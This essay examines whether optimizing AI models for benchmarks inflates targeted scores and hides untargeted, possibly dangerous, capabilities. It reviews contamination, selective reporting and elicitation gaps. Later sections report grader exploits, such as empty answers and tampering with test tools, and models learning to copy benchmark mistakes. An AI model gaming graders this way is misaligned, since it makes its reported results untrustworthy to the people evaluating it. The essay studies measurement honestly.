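# Whether optimizing for benchmarks overstates the AI abilities it targets and understates the rest

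## What is the claimed asymmetry, and what would follow from it?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One common complaint is that companies tune their models toward the tests they advertise, so scores overstate ability. Another is that tests can miss abilities that nobody has trained for or tried hard to draw out. The claimed asymmetry is that benchmarks overstate the abilities developers target and understate the rest, including dangerous capabilities such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. If the claim is right, AI's disappointing results in ordinary work are poor evidence that people also overrate its dangerous capabilities.

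### Benchmarks, and which ones developers aim at

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "benchmark" to the horizontal groove that surveyors used to cut into a surface as a reference point for measuring heights. An AI benchmark consists mainly of a test set, which pairs each input with its correct output, and a metric, which turns a model's answers into a score, usually a single number. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the method to splitting the data in two, letting model builders do whatever they like with the training part, and ranking the models on the test part. The method depends on a held-out test, meaning one that nobody used, directly or indirectly, in building the model.

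Companies care a great deal about the ranking. Eriksson's team cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. The European Union's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

Not every ability attracts this effort. Programming and mathematics do, because there is a market for them and software can check the answers. Automatic checks are useful for training as well as testing, because in reinforcement learning a model practises tasks and receives a reward for each success. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, observe that anyone who can specify a task well enough to benchmark it can also optimize for it, and that some leading evaluation platforms now double as training platforms. Reiter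 (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, complains that the field is fixated on tests that are easy to run and measure easy things. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* finds no major benchmark for two of the most common uses of AI, reviewing work and structuring data.

An ability is targeted if developers deliberately train, tune or select for it, usually because a reported benchmark measures it. All other abilities are untargeted, though they may still improve as a side effect. Editing a colleague's report may be an example of an untargeted ability.

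Firms can also influence which tests exist. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that when scores affect a firm's market access or reputation, the firm has an incentive to steer benchmark design toward its own strengths, and that the incentive grows with the stakes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of AI providers and their customers, shows the kind of skew this might produce. Its 13 benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than the simulated customers need, and give too little weight to communication early in a run and to safety late in one. The paper modelled these benchmarks on the tests of 2023, so the skew is an input to the simulation and weak evidence about the tests of 2026.

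### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized the wording that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to benchmarks. It argues that a score is valid only while it tracks the ability behind it, and that once developers optimize for the score, whether by training on data that includes test items or by reporting selectively, it increasingly measures the optimization.

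A rising score can reflect real improvement even if part of the gain is inflated. A student who drills on old papers for an algebra exam learns some algebra, which will help on any algebra exam, but also learns one examiner's habits, which won't help when somebody else sets the paper. Score inflation is the part of a score that does not carry over to other tests of the same ability. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the pseudonymous researcher shash42 suggests that benchmark designers look for inflation in advance by imagining a model trained on enough similar problems to score 90%, then asking what it would still be unable to do.

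Ability and inflation can grow together. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the metric M as the real goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ

They represent optimization as selection. They keep only the cases where the metric M exceeds a threshold m, then raise m and track the goal G. Four outcomes are possible. With no Goodhart effect, the metric stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation between metric and goal fades to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, the goal's expected value stays below a ceiling that is lower than its maximum. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum.

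Which outcome occurs depends on how the discrepancy behaves. Let G and ξ follow normal distributions with variances a and b and covariance c, and let G vary more than ξ. Then, for high thresholds,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, about three quarters of each extra point of score is real and one quarter is inflation, so both keep growing, but ability grows faster. This changes if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large discrepancies also tend to accompany small values of the goal. In that case, the highest scores come almost entirely from the discrepancy, and the expected value of the goal falls toward zero. They leave it to others to determine which kind of tail real benchmarks have.

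*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes. Regressional Goodhart occurs because the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a system outside the range where the correlation held. It is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. The other two are causal and adversarial Goodhart.

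According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), showing that optimization caused a particular gap requires a study whose design is fixed in advance. The study should record how developers selected the model, what it scored on the benchmark, and how it did on an independent measure of the same ability. If every model scores near the top of a benchmark, or if its questions leaked into training data, there is reason to suspect inflated scores, but neither fact alone shows that optimization caused the inflation.

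### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, using methods such as better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing time and further training. A model may fail a task when it has to answer immediately but pass when it can run code, check the result and try again. Performance also depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions while it works. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance on a test and the same model's performance when evaluators elicit its abilities well.

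Some of the failures behind this gap are trivial. Kapoor and colleagues mention agents (models that act through software over many steps) that fail because they meet a CAPTCHA, hit a limit on requests or get stuck on a fragile button. Limited budgets also contribute to the gap. The AI company Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one experiment in which its Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Benchmark developers can't afford to spend that much on each of hundreds of tasks. Benchmarks therefore tend to report average performance on modest budgets, while people worried about danger want to know the best a model can do with ample resources.

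In the podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (AXRP, 2024), Barnes contrasts the usual benchmark, which is just a data set, with an evaluation protocol. Under the protocol, evaluators run the model on a practice set of tasks and remove the failures unrelated to ability before moving to the test set.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), ties how much elicitation effort is enough to how much effort a motivated bad actor would make. It also concedes that some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear place to stop. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends on the assumed adversary, and the same model has a different gap for an amateur than for a national intelligence service.

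### The argument in four steps

The full argument seems to have no canonical statement. People usually make one half of it or the other. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Optimization inflates scores on targeted abilities.
2. Untargeted abilities get neither that inflation nor full elicitation.
3. Dangerous capabilities are untargeted.
4. So gaps between benchmark scores and practical results are weak evidence about dangerous capabilities.

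If a model's coding score is too high because developers trained for it, then a score that nobody trained for needs no such correction, and may need to be adjusted upward. Someone who sees a model with high coding scores do badly on a real project might mark down all its other scores by the same amount, including its score on a test of weapons knowledge. If the argument is right, that uniform discount is a mistake.

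The first three steps don't establish the conclusion. Results in use fall short of test scores partly because of inflation and partly because of loss in practice, the drop from well-elicited test performance to results in real use that has causes other than inflation. Real instructions are vague, real systems are unfamiliar, and small errors accumulate over long jobs. Nothing in the first three steps shows that dangerous capabilities are exempt from this loss. The conclusion follows only if most of the shortfall in ordinary work comes from inflation, or if dangerous uses suffer less loss than ordinary ones.

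The claim that benchmark-driven development pushes untargeted abilities "downward" is also ambiguous. It may mean that tests measure those abilities too low, or that training for something else weakens them. Suppose an ability stood at 50 on some scale before a round of tuning, and a test afterwards gives 40. The ability may still be 50 and the evaluators didn't try hard enough to elicit it, in which case a determined attacker can get 50 out of the model. Or the tuning may have damaged the ability, and 40 is correct. Kapoor and colleagues give an example of the second case, in which a habit of always guessing raises a model's accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions but harms its support for clinical decisions.

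The four-step argument depends on the evaluators being lazy. If training has truly weakened a dangerous capability, the low score is accurate and nobody has underestimated anything. The distinction between a weakened capability and a poorly elicited one is a little unclear, because elicitation can include further training. If a small amount of retraining brings the score back to 50, an attacker who can retrain the model has the capability in effect, and it makes sense to count the missing 10 points as an elicitation gap.

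### A simple model

Two equations keep the terms apart:

measured score = ability + inflation − elicitation gap

result in use = ability − loss in practice

Ability here means what the model does on a fair test with good elicitation. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the shortfall that users notice:

measured score − result in use = inflation + loss in practice − elicitation gap

In an invented example, a model scores 80 on a coding benchmark and 50 in real use. Developers work hard to get the best out of their coding models, so we can assume the elicitation gap is zero. Inflation and loss in practice then add up to 30 points, but the scores don't show how those points are split. The model's coding ability is 50 if all 30 points are inflation, and 80 if they are all loss in practice.

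If a dangerous ability measures 40, with no inflation and an elicitation gap of 10, the actual ability is 50. Its performance in use depends on how much is lost in practice, which nobody has observed. One option is to assume the same loss as for coding.

| How coding's 30 points divide | Coding ability | Loss in practice (assumed equal) | Dangerous ability | Dangerous ability's result in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
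| All inflation | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Half and half | 65 | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| All loss in practice | 80 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

The crude discount takes 30 points off a score of 40, leaving 10. Every row comes out higher than that, so on these numbers the crude discount underestimates the dangerous ability even in the case least favourable to the asymmetry. The ability's performance in the world ranges from above its test score in the top row to half that score in the bottom row. With no inflation, an ability can outperform its test only if the elicitation gap exceeds the loss in practice, which here means a loss of less than 10 points.

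The advantage over the crude discount is also easily lost. If the dangerous score is inflated by 10 points after all, the ability falls to 40 and the bottom row yields 10, the same as the crude discount.

Equal loss is a strong assumption. Writing a program to a customer's taste and breaking into a server are different jobs, and there is no obvious reason why messy conditions should reduce performance equally in both. Adding the terms is also a simplification, since inflation and ability may depend on each other, as they do in some of Majka and El-Mhamdi's cases. Measurement is a harder problem. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that one normally cannot estimate the gap between a score and an ability without an outside measurement of the ability. Customers supply something like that for coding every day. For a dangerous capability, the equivalent would be actual attacks or trials that imitate them. People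 who accept both equations can therefore still disagree completely about the risk, because they disagree about the sizes of the terms.

### Earlier versions of each half

The claim that optimizing for a test inflates its scores is much older than language models. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that achievement tests lose their value as indicators once scores become the goal of teaching. He added that the tests then distort the education itself, so the worry about real damage to untested abilities is also old.

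The claim about underestimation came later, and at first it concerned researchers' writing more than test results. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers in language processing, embarrassed by their field's hype, had started to imply that the best systems were weaker than they were. One of Bowman's cases is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who altered the passages in a reading test in a way that fooled software but not people. The best system they studied scored 39 and 50 on two versions of the altered test. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 and 77, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

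Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a model from 2018. This lag can matter a lot, since on one commonsense test BERT did slightly worse than chance while the newer DeBERTa reached 96%. Bowman objected to interpreting absolute scores on tests made up of questions a model has already got wrong, because one could build such a test on which a careful human would score zero.

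The proposed remedy was a rule of thumb that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was a deliberate trap. Bowman explains in a footnote that successes need no matching rule because researchers tend to repeat a success, but not a failure, on the next generation of models. This asymmetry is between old reports of failure and old reports of success. It doesn't depend on whether developers targeted the ability, and it would arise even if every test had perfect elicitation.

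The lag has since grown, at least on one measure. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. Among those whose models could be placed on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, the median paper's models trailed the best public model by 10.45 points, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models a major version and a tier apart, differ by 7.9 points. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The size of the lag is less certain than its direction. Most papers don't state when they ran their tests, and among the 746 that do and whose models the index covers, the median gap is only 3.52 points. *Frontier Lag* did not rerun any of the experiments on better models, so it doesn't show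 how many of the negative findings would still hold.

Listwan (2024), in *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, an essay written for a course on AI safety, comes closer to separating targeted abilities from dangerous ones. Listwan writes that most benchmarks cover commercially valuable skills such as mathematics and programming, which firms have a strong incentive to optimize for. Far fewer cover persuasion, deception, autonomous harmful action or self-proliferation (a model's ability to acquire resources and keep itself running). Listwan gives two reasons: companies may not want to draw attention to alarming abilities, and such abilities are hard to define and standardize. Checking whether a model has manipulated someone, for example, requires an elaborate experiment, while a mathematics answer is easy to check.

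Listwan gives a sound explanation of why the tests were missing, but it does not establish the four-step argument, because an ability without a test has no score that could be too low. Listwan also does not measure inflation on the commercial side.

The part of the argument about elicitation comes from Barnett and Thiergart (2024). *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that a success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure is weak evidence that it lacks one, because another team may find a better method. For example, GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of a set of software flaws to 71% under a different harness. The paper adds that misuse risk depends on what people can get the model to do, whereas a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes might use abilities that no evaluator managed to elicit.

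### The argument as it stands in 2026

Kapoor and colleagues have probably given the clearest recent account of how benchmarks come to both overstate and understate AI abilities, but they do not assign overstatement to targeted abilities and understatement to the rest. The same coding benchmark can overstate a model's ability because the model trained on similar problems, and understate it because a CAPTCHA blocked the model. Their own experiment suggests that benchmarks can understate even software development, one of the most heavily targeted abilities. They asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, at a total cost of about $1,000, of which development accounted for $25. They present this result as an early warning of a kind that ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to provide.

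The premise that dangerous capabilities are untargeted has become harder to defend for hacking. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater of the security company Armadin says current tests cover maybe "the most bare bones fundamentals", which supports the view that their scores are weak evidence of what models can do in a real network. But Slater also says that Armadin's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise, so Armadin was targeting hacking ability. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, voices a suspicion that companies whose models all score 95% are training on the benchmark. If he is right, some hacking scores are inflated in the same way that coding scores are said to be.

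Company policy gives a reason to doubt step 2, on weak elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to fine-tune models on the dangerous capability being tested and to give them whichever tools maximize performance. A company that kept this promise might elicit a model's hacking ability more thoroughly than its ability to edit a report. The reviewers scored the promise at 75% and asked, among other things, how much computing power the fine-tuning would use.

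Other critics dispute the conclusion directly. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that a benchmark is a fixed sample from fixed conditions, so a high score cannot show how a model will do when conditions change. This applies to hacking tests as much as to coding tests, and it is a reason to expect somewhat worse performance in practice on both. It also means that a low score cannot show how a model would do under conditions that suit it better. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the scepticism about inflated benchmarks to Anthropic's reports of how well its Claude Mythos model can hack. One reader replied that the post holds evidence for AI abilities to a stricter standard than evidence against them, which is roughly the complaint Bowman made five years earlier.

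The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts the main observation on each side. Laboratory tests often overestimate how useful AI systems are in real settings, and it is difficult to prove that a system cannot do something dangerous, because performance depends heavily on the prompt and the examples. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes from these facts, rightly it seems, that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists. The second premise requires an actual elicitation gap, not just a possible one.

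For anyone who must decide on a release before that gap is known, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results on dangerous capabilities as lower bounds and adding a conservative safety margin. In the invented example, a margin of 10 points would have been exactly right for the ability but too large for the result in use in two of the table's three rows.

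## How much do developers' efforts inflate the scores they report?

In the invented coding example, the estimate of danger depended on how much of the 30-point shortfall was inflation. Scores can be inflated when test items end up in the training data, or when developers train on material that resembles the test. Developers can also try many versions of a model and publish the best one, or report only the tests on which it does well. A model can also get a passing grade without doing the task. There is a documented case of each, but much less evidence about how many points each one adds to a leading model's score.

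### Test items in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Most popular benchmarks are public, and developers train on enormous crawls of the web, so this can happen by accident.

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, deliberately trained language models on test answers to see how far this contamination could inflate scores. The models had fewer than 250 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, and the answers came from HELM-lite, a suite of ten public benchmarks. One model, a cut-down version of the older BART, scored 89.7% on the general-knowledge exam MMLU after training on that exam's test set, compared with 80.9% for the top model on the leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored below 3% on the other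 nine benchmarks. When the researchers trained it on nine test sets at once, it beat the leaders on all nine but got 0% on the tenth, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would have earned about 25%.

Almost all of those scores were inflation. But nobody could sell such a model, so we can infer little from the experiment about how much contamination raises the scores of real products.

SWE-bench Verified, for a while the standard test of AI programming, is a more realistic case. OpenAI released its 500 problems, drawn from 12 open-source Python projects, in August 2024. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*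 (2026) gives two reasons, one that would make scores too high and one that would make them too low.

One reason is that the tests reject correct work. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out. If nobody could pass the faulty problems fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

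The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording. Gemini did so from little more than a problem's ID, and got the line numbers right. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking, so it could have given some away, but OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for such leaks.

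OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination was worth, but one detail allows a rough guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on at least one of them its written reasoning drew on the project's later release notes. Thirty-one problems are 6.2% of the benchmark. Some may have been lucky guesses, and memory may also have helped on ordinary problems, so six points is neither a minimum nor a maximum. It does suggest inflation of several points, not several tens of points. The faulty tests may have cost the same model as much or more, so it's possible that this famously contaminated benchmark understated how well models fix the faults described to them. (Whether a project's maintainers would accept the code is another matter.)

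Epoch AI, the research group behind the capability index mentioned earlier, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. OpenAI switched to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's probes found some contamination there too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

The most direct way to measure inflation is to write a new version of an old test. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems tended to drop more. The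 leading models dropped little or not at all. This is encouraging, but those models could already solve nearly every problem, so memorized answers would have raised their scores very little.

### Training on material that resembles the test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train a model for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes adding test-style questions to the training data and choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. They don't regard it as cheating, but they object that models get different amounts of it, so differences in scores partly reflect how much each model was prepared for the test.

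Their remedy is to give every model the same large dose of practice before the test. They applied it to 56 base models, meaning models that have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention exam-like training data, and fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. α is how fast accuracy rises with computing power after that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with equal computing power.

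The newer models initially led the older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before the MMLU test, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before the GSM8K test. The lead fell to half a point on each, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The training raised the older models' scores a great deal and the newer models' scores only a little, presumably because the newer models had already had similar training.

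Newer models might differ from older ones in other ways, so the researchers also produced the effect deliberately. They trained copies of the older models for the tests and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, and the gap disappeared once both groups had been trained this way.

Another experiment changed only the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. These are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant lead under that method. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice exams, and memorized answers do not seem to be the main cause of their lead.

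Part of that is inflation in the strict sense, since the gain disappears when the same questions come in another format. The arithmetic result is harder to classify. If an ability that a little retraining brings out counts as part of the elicitation gap, then the newer models' scores were about right and the older models' scores were too low. The same 19 points can therefore be evidence that optimizing for benchmarks overstates the abilities it targets or that it understates the rest, depending on which group's score one takes as correct.

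The result also doesn't mean that AI stopped improving in 2023. The equation holds computing power constant, and developers kept using more of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern in 36 chat and instruction-following models. But their method requires retraining each model, which outsiders mostly can't do with the leading commercial systems. The method also works less well for reasoning tasks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that training the same model on different sets of reasoning problems can produce quite different scores, so the choice of practice material can decide the comparison. It proposes a form of reinforcement learning during the test itself, which needs no separate practice set.

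Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind the equal-practice method, published a book on benchmarks in 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and that they have driven progress anyway. The book, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is mainly about rankings. In it, Hardt asks whether one would rather have the better student or the worse student who prepared more for the exam. Anyone who wants the better student has to adjust for preparation, and equal practice is one way to do that. On this view, today's raw rankings reflect both ability and preparation, but a ranking made after equal practice can still show which model is better.

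Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* gives slightly more support to raw rankings. It describes an experiment in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new, harder version of a familiar test. Every system's score fell, but the order of the systems hardly changed. The lab treats this as proof only that rankings can hold when scores fall, because training aimed at a particular benchmark can change the order as well as the scores.

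### What a model can learn from a benchmark's mistakes

Inflation is unusually easy to see in speech recognition, because the reference transcripts used for scoring are sometimes wrong. VoxPopuli, a standard benchmark of speeches in the European Parliament, scores a model by its word error rate, the number of word errors as a share of the words in the reference transcript. A transcript may have only "Mr President" where the speaker said "Thank you, Mr President". A model then scores better by repeating the transcriber's mistake than by writing down what the speaker said.

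In August 2026, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI, a company that builds voice systems, used such mistakes to look for benchmark optimization in 11 open speech models (*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*). To find wrong transcripts, they looked for places where four otherwise accurate models all disagreed with the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 apparent mistakes, and of those they could compare with human corrections, 93% matched. The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes, while no other model reproduced more than 10%.

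The researchers also silenced numbers in the recordings. Models should rarely get a silenced number right, yet on LibriSpeech, a benchmark of audiobooks, the top models still filled in the exact number about 40% of the time. Several models did slightly worse on new recordings from the same kind of source. Some also switched between "Mr" and "Mister" to match each benchmark's spelling convention.

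These habits depended on narrow cues in the sound. Copies of the benchmark speakers' voices triggered them, but for many models a generic voice reading the same words had much less effect. For five of the models, adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a benchmark clip largely removed the effect. So the models could often transcribe the words correctly, but training had led them to do something else when a recording sounded like the benchmark. The gain on the test had little to do with general ability, though it may not have reduced that ability either.

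About 3% of the words in the reference transcripts carry a flagged mistake. A model that reproduces 30% of these mistakes instead of 10% would lower its measured error rate by roughly 0.6 percentage points, and one that reproduces 18% would lower it by roughly 0.2. The top six models have error rates of 5.4% to 5.8%, and the next best has 6.5%. Copied mistakes could therefore explain a substantial part of the gap between the top group and its nearest rivals, enough to matter to a buyer who compares models on this benchmark alone.

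Lebryk and colleagues could not establish how the habits arose. In the public version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the speakers in the test set also appear in the training set, but the models copied mistakes no more often for those speakers than for the others. Most of the models that copied mistakes most often had trained on less than a million hours of speech, while Qwen3, which had trained on 40 million, rarely copied them. Perhaps broad training makes a model less dependent on one benchmark's quirks, though 11 models are too few to be sure.

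### Choosing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena relies on users' votes instead of an answer key. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into scores. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes that aren't ties.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had privately tested many variants of a model on Arena and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, a competitor whose models also appear on Arena.

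Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the model's true score plus some luck, and the winner is likely to have had good luck. For N variants with uncertain scores,

E[max(score₁, …, score_N)] > E[score of any one variant]

Arena's margins of error in the experiments below were around ±20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points above its true score. Singh and colleagues report larger effects from simulations with variants of differing quality, but their figures conflict. They give about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text.

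In a test on the real leaderboard, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. This is true, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes only its best score. LMArena also says that its testing policy is the same for everyone and that large companies submit more variants because they develop more models.

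LMArena's other defence is stronger. When variants really differ, choosing the winner also selects a model that people prefer, which LMArena considers a good thing, according to The Decoder. More votes would remove an advantage due to luck, but not one due to real preference. How much of the gain counts as inflation depends on whether Arena's voters like the same things as other users, and on whether the winning model is the one released to the public.

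Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena's leaderboard, where it reached second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta labelled the model as experimental, but many users assumed that it matched the public release, which turned out to lack its long, expressive, emoji-filled answers. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. LMArena then tightened its rules. The customized model may well have deserved its score, but people could learn little from that score about the model they could download.

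Companies can also learn from the votes and prompts that their entries attract. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. They also trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little. This is close to a textbook case of score inflation, though it involves one modest model and a test that only imitates Arena.

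Developers can choose among harnesses as well as among models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) excludes specialized SWE-bench Verified harnesses from its data, partly because heavy tuning for one benchmark would misrepresent a model's overall ability. Scores are easier to compare when every model runs in the same simple harness, as in the tests SWE-bench's maintainers ran in February 2026. Willison welcomed those results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) because they weren't self-reported by the companies. The gain from a better harness is still a real improvement if customers receive the harness too and it works on their problems.

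### Choosing which tests to report

A company can give an inflated impression without changing any scores by publishing only the good ones. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2025, were highlighted by many developers.

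This gives developers plenty of room to choose flattering tests, but it doesn't show how often they do so. The releases include models for images, sound and video as well as text, and developers would be expected to test a video model differently from a programming model. Baack and colleagues also didn't have the scores that companies chose not to publish, so they could not estimate how much selective reporting inflates results. They excluded the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, where less flattering results may appear.

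Their data gives some support to the idea that firms influence which tests exist. About 44% of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry, against 39% in academia. Among benchmarks that first appeared in 2025 and were highlighted by Western developers, the industry share was 64.5%. But the fact that a company helped write a benchmark doesn't prove that it tilted the test in its own favor.

### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

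Many newer benchmarks give a model a computer to work on and use a program to decide whether it succeeded. If that program has a weakness, a model can earn points without doing the work. *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, describes near-perfect scores achieved on several leading benchmarks of this kind without solving a single task. Submitting an empty pair of brackets was enough on FieldWorkArena, while the exploit for Terminal-Bench involved tampering with the software tools on the test machine.

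Like the tiny models that memorized HELM-lite, this result shows that inflation could reach nearly 100 points, but not how often a commercial model finds such tricks while trying to pass. Reinforcement learning could encourage them, since it rewards whatever the grader accepts. But a perfect score from an empty answer is easy to spot if anyone reads the answers, so the more worrying exploits are probably those that inflate a score by a few points and go unnoticed.

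### Comparing reported and unreported benchmarks

All these cases concern particular tests. The broadest attempt to measure the overall effect comes from Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also funded the work. They put models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The researchers estimated these quantities from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

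They then asked whether models look more capable on benchmarks that companies advertise. They called a benchmark "optimized for" if any of eight major developers had publicly reported a score on it. The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. This left 9 reported benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and the mathematics test FrontierMath. They compared these with the 10 unreported benchmarks that covered the most models.

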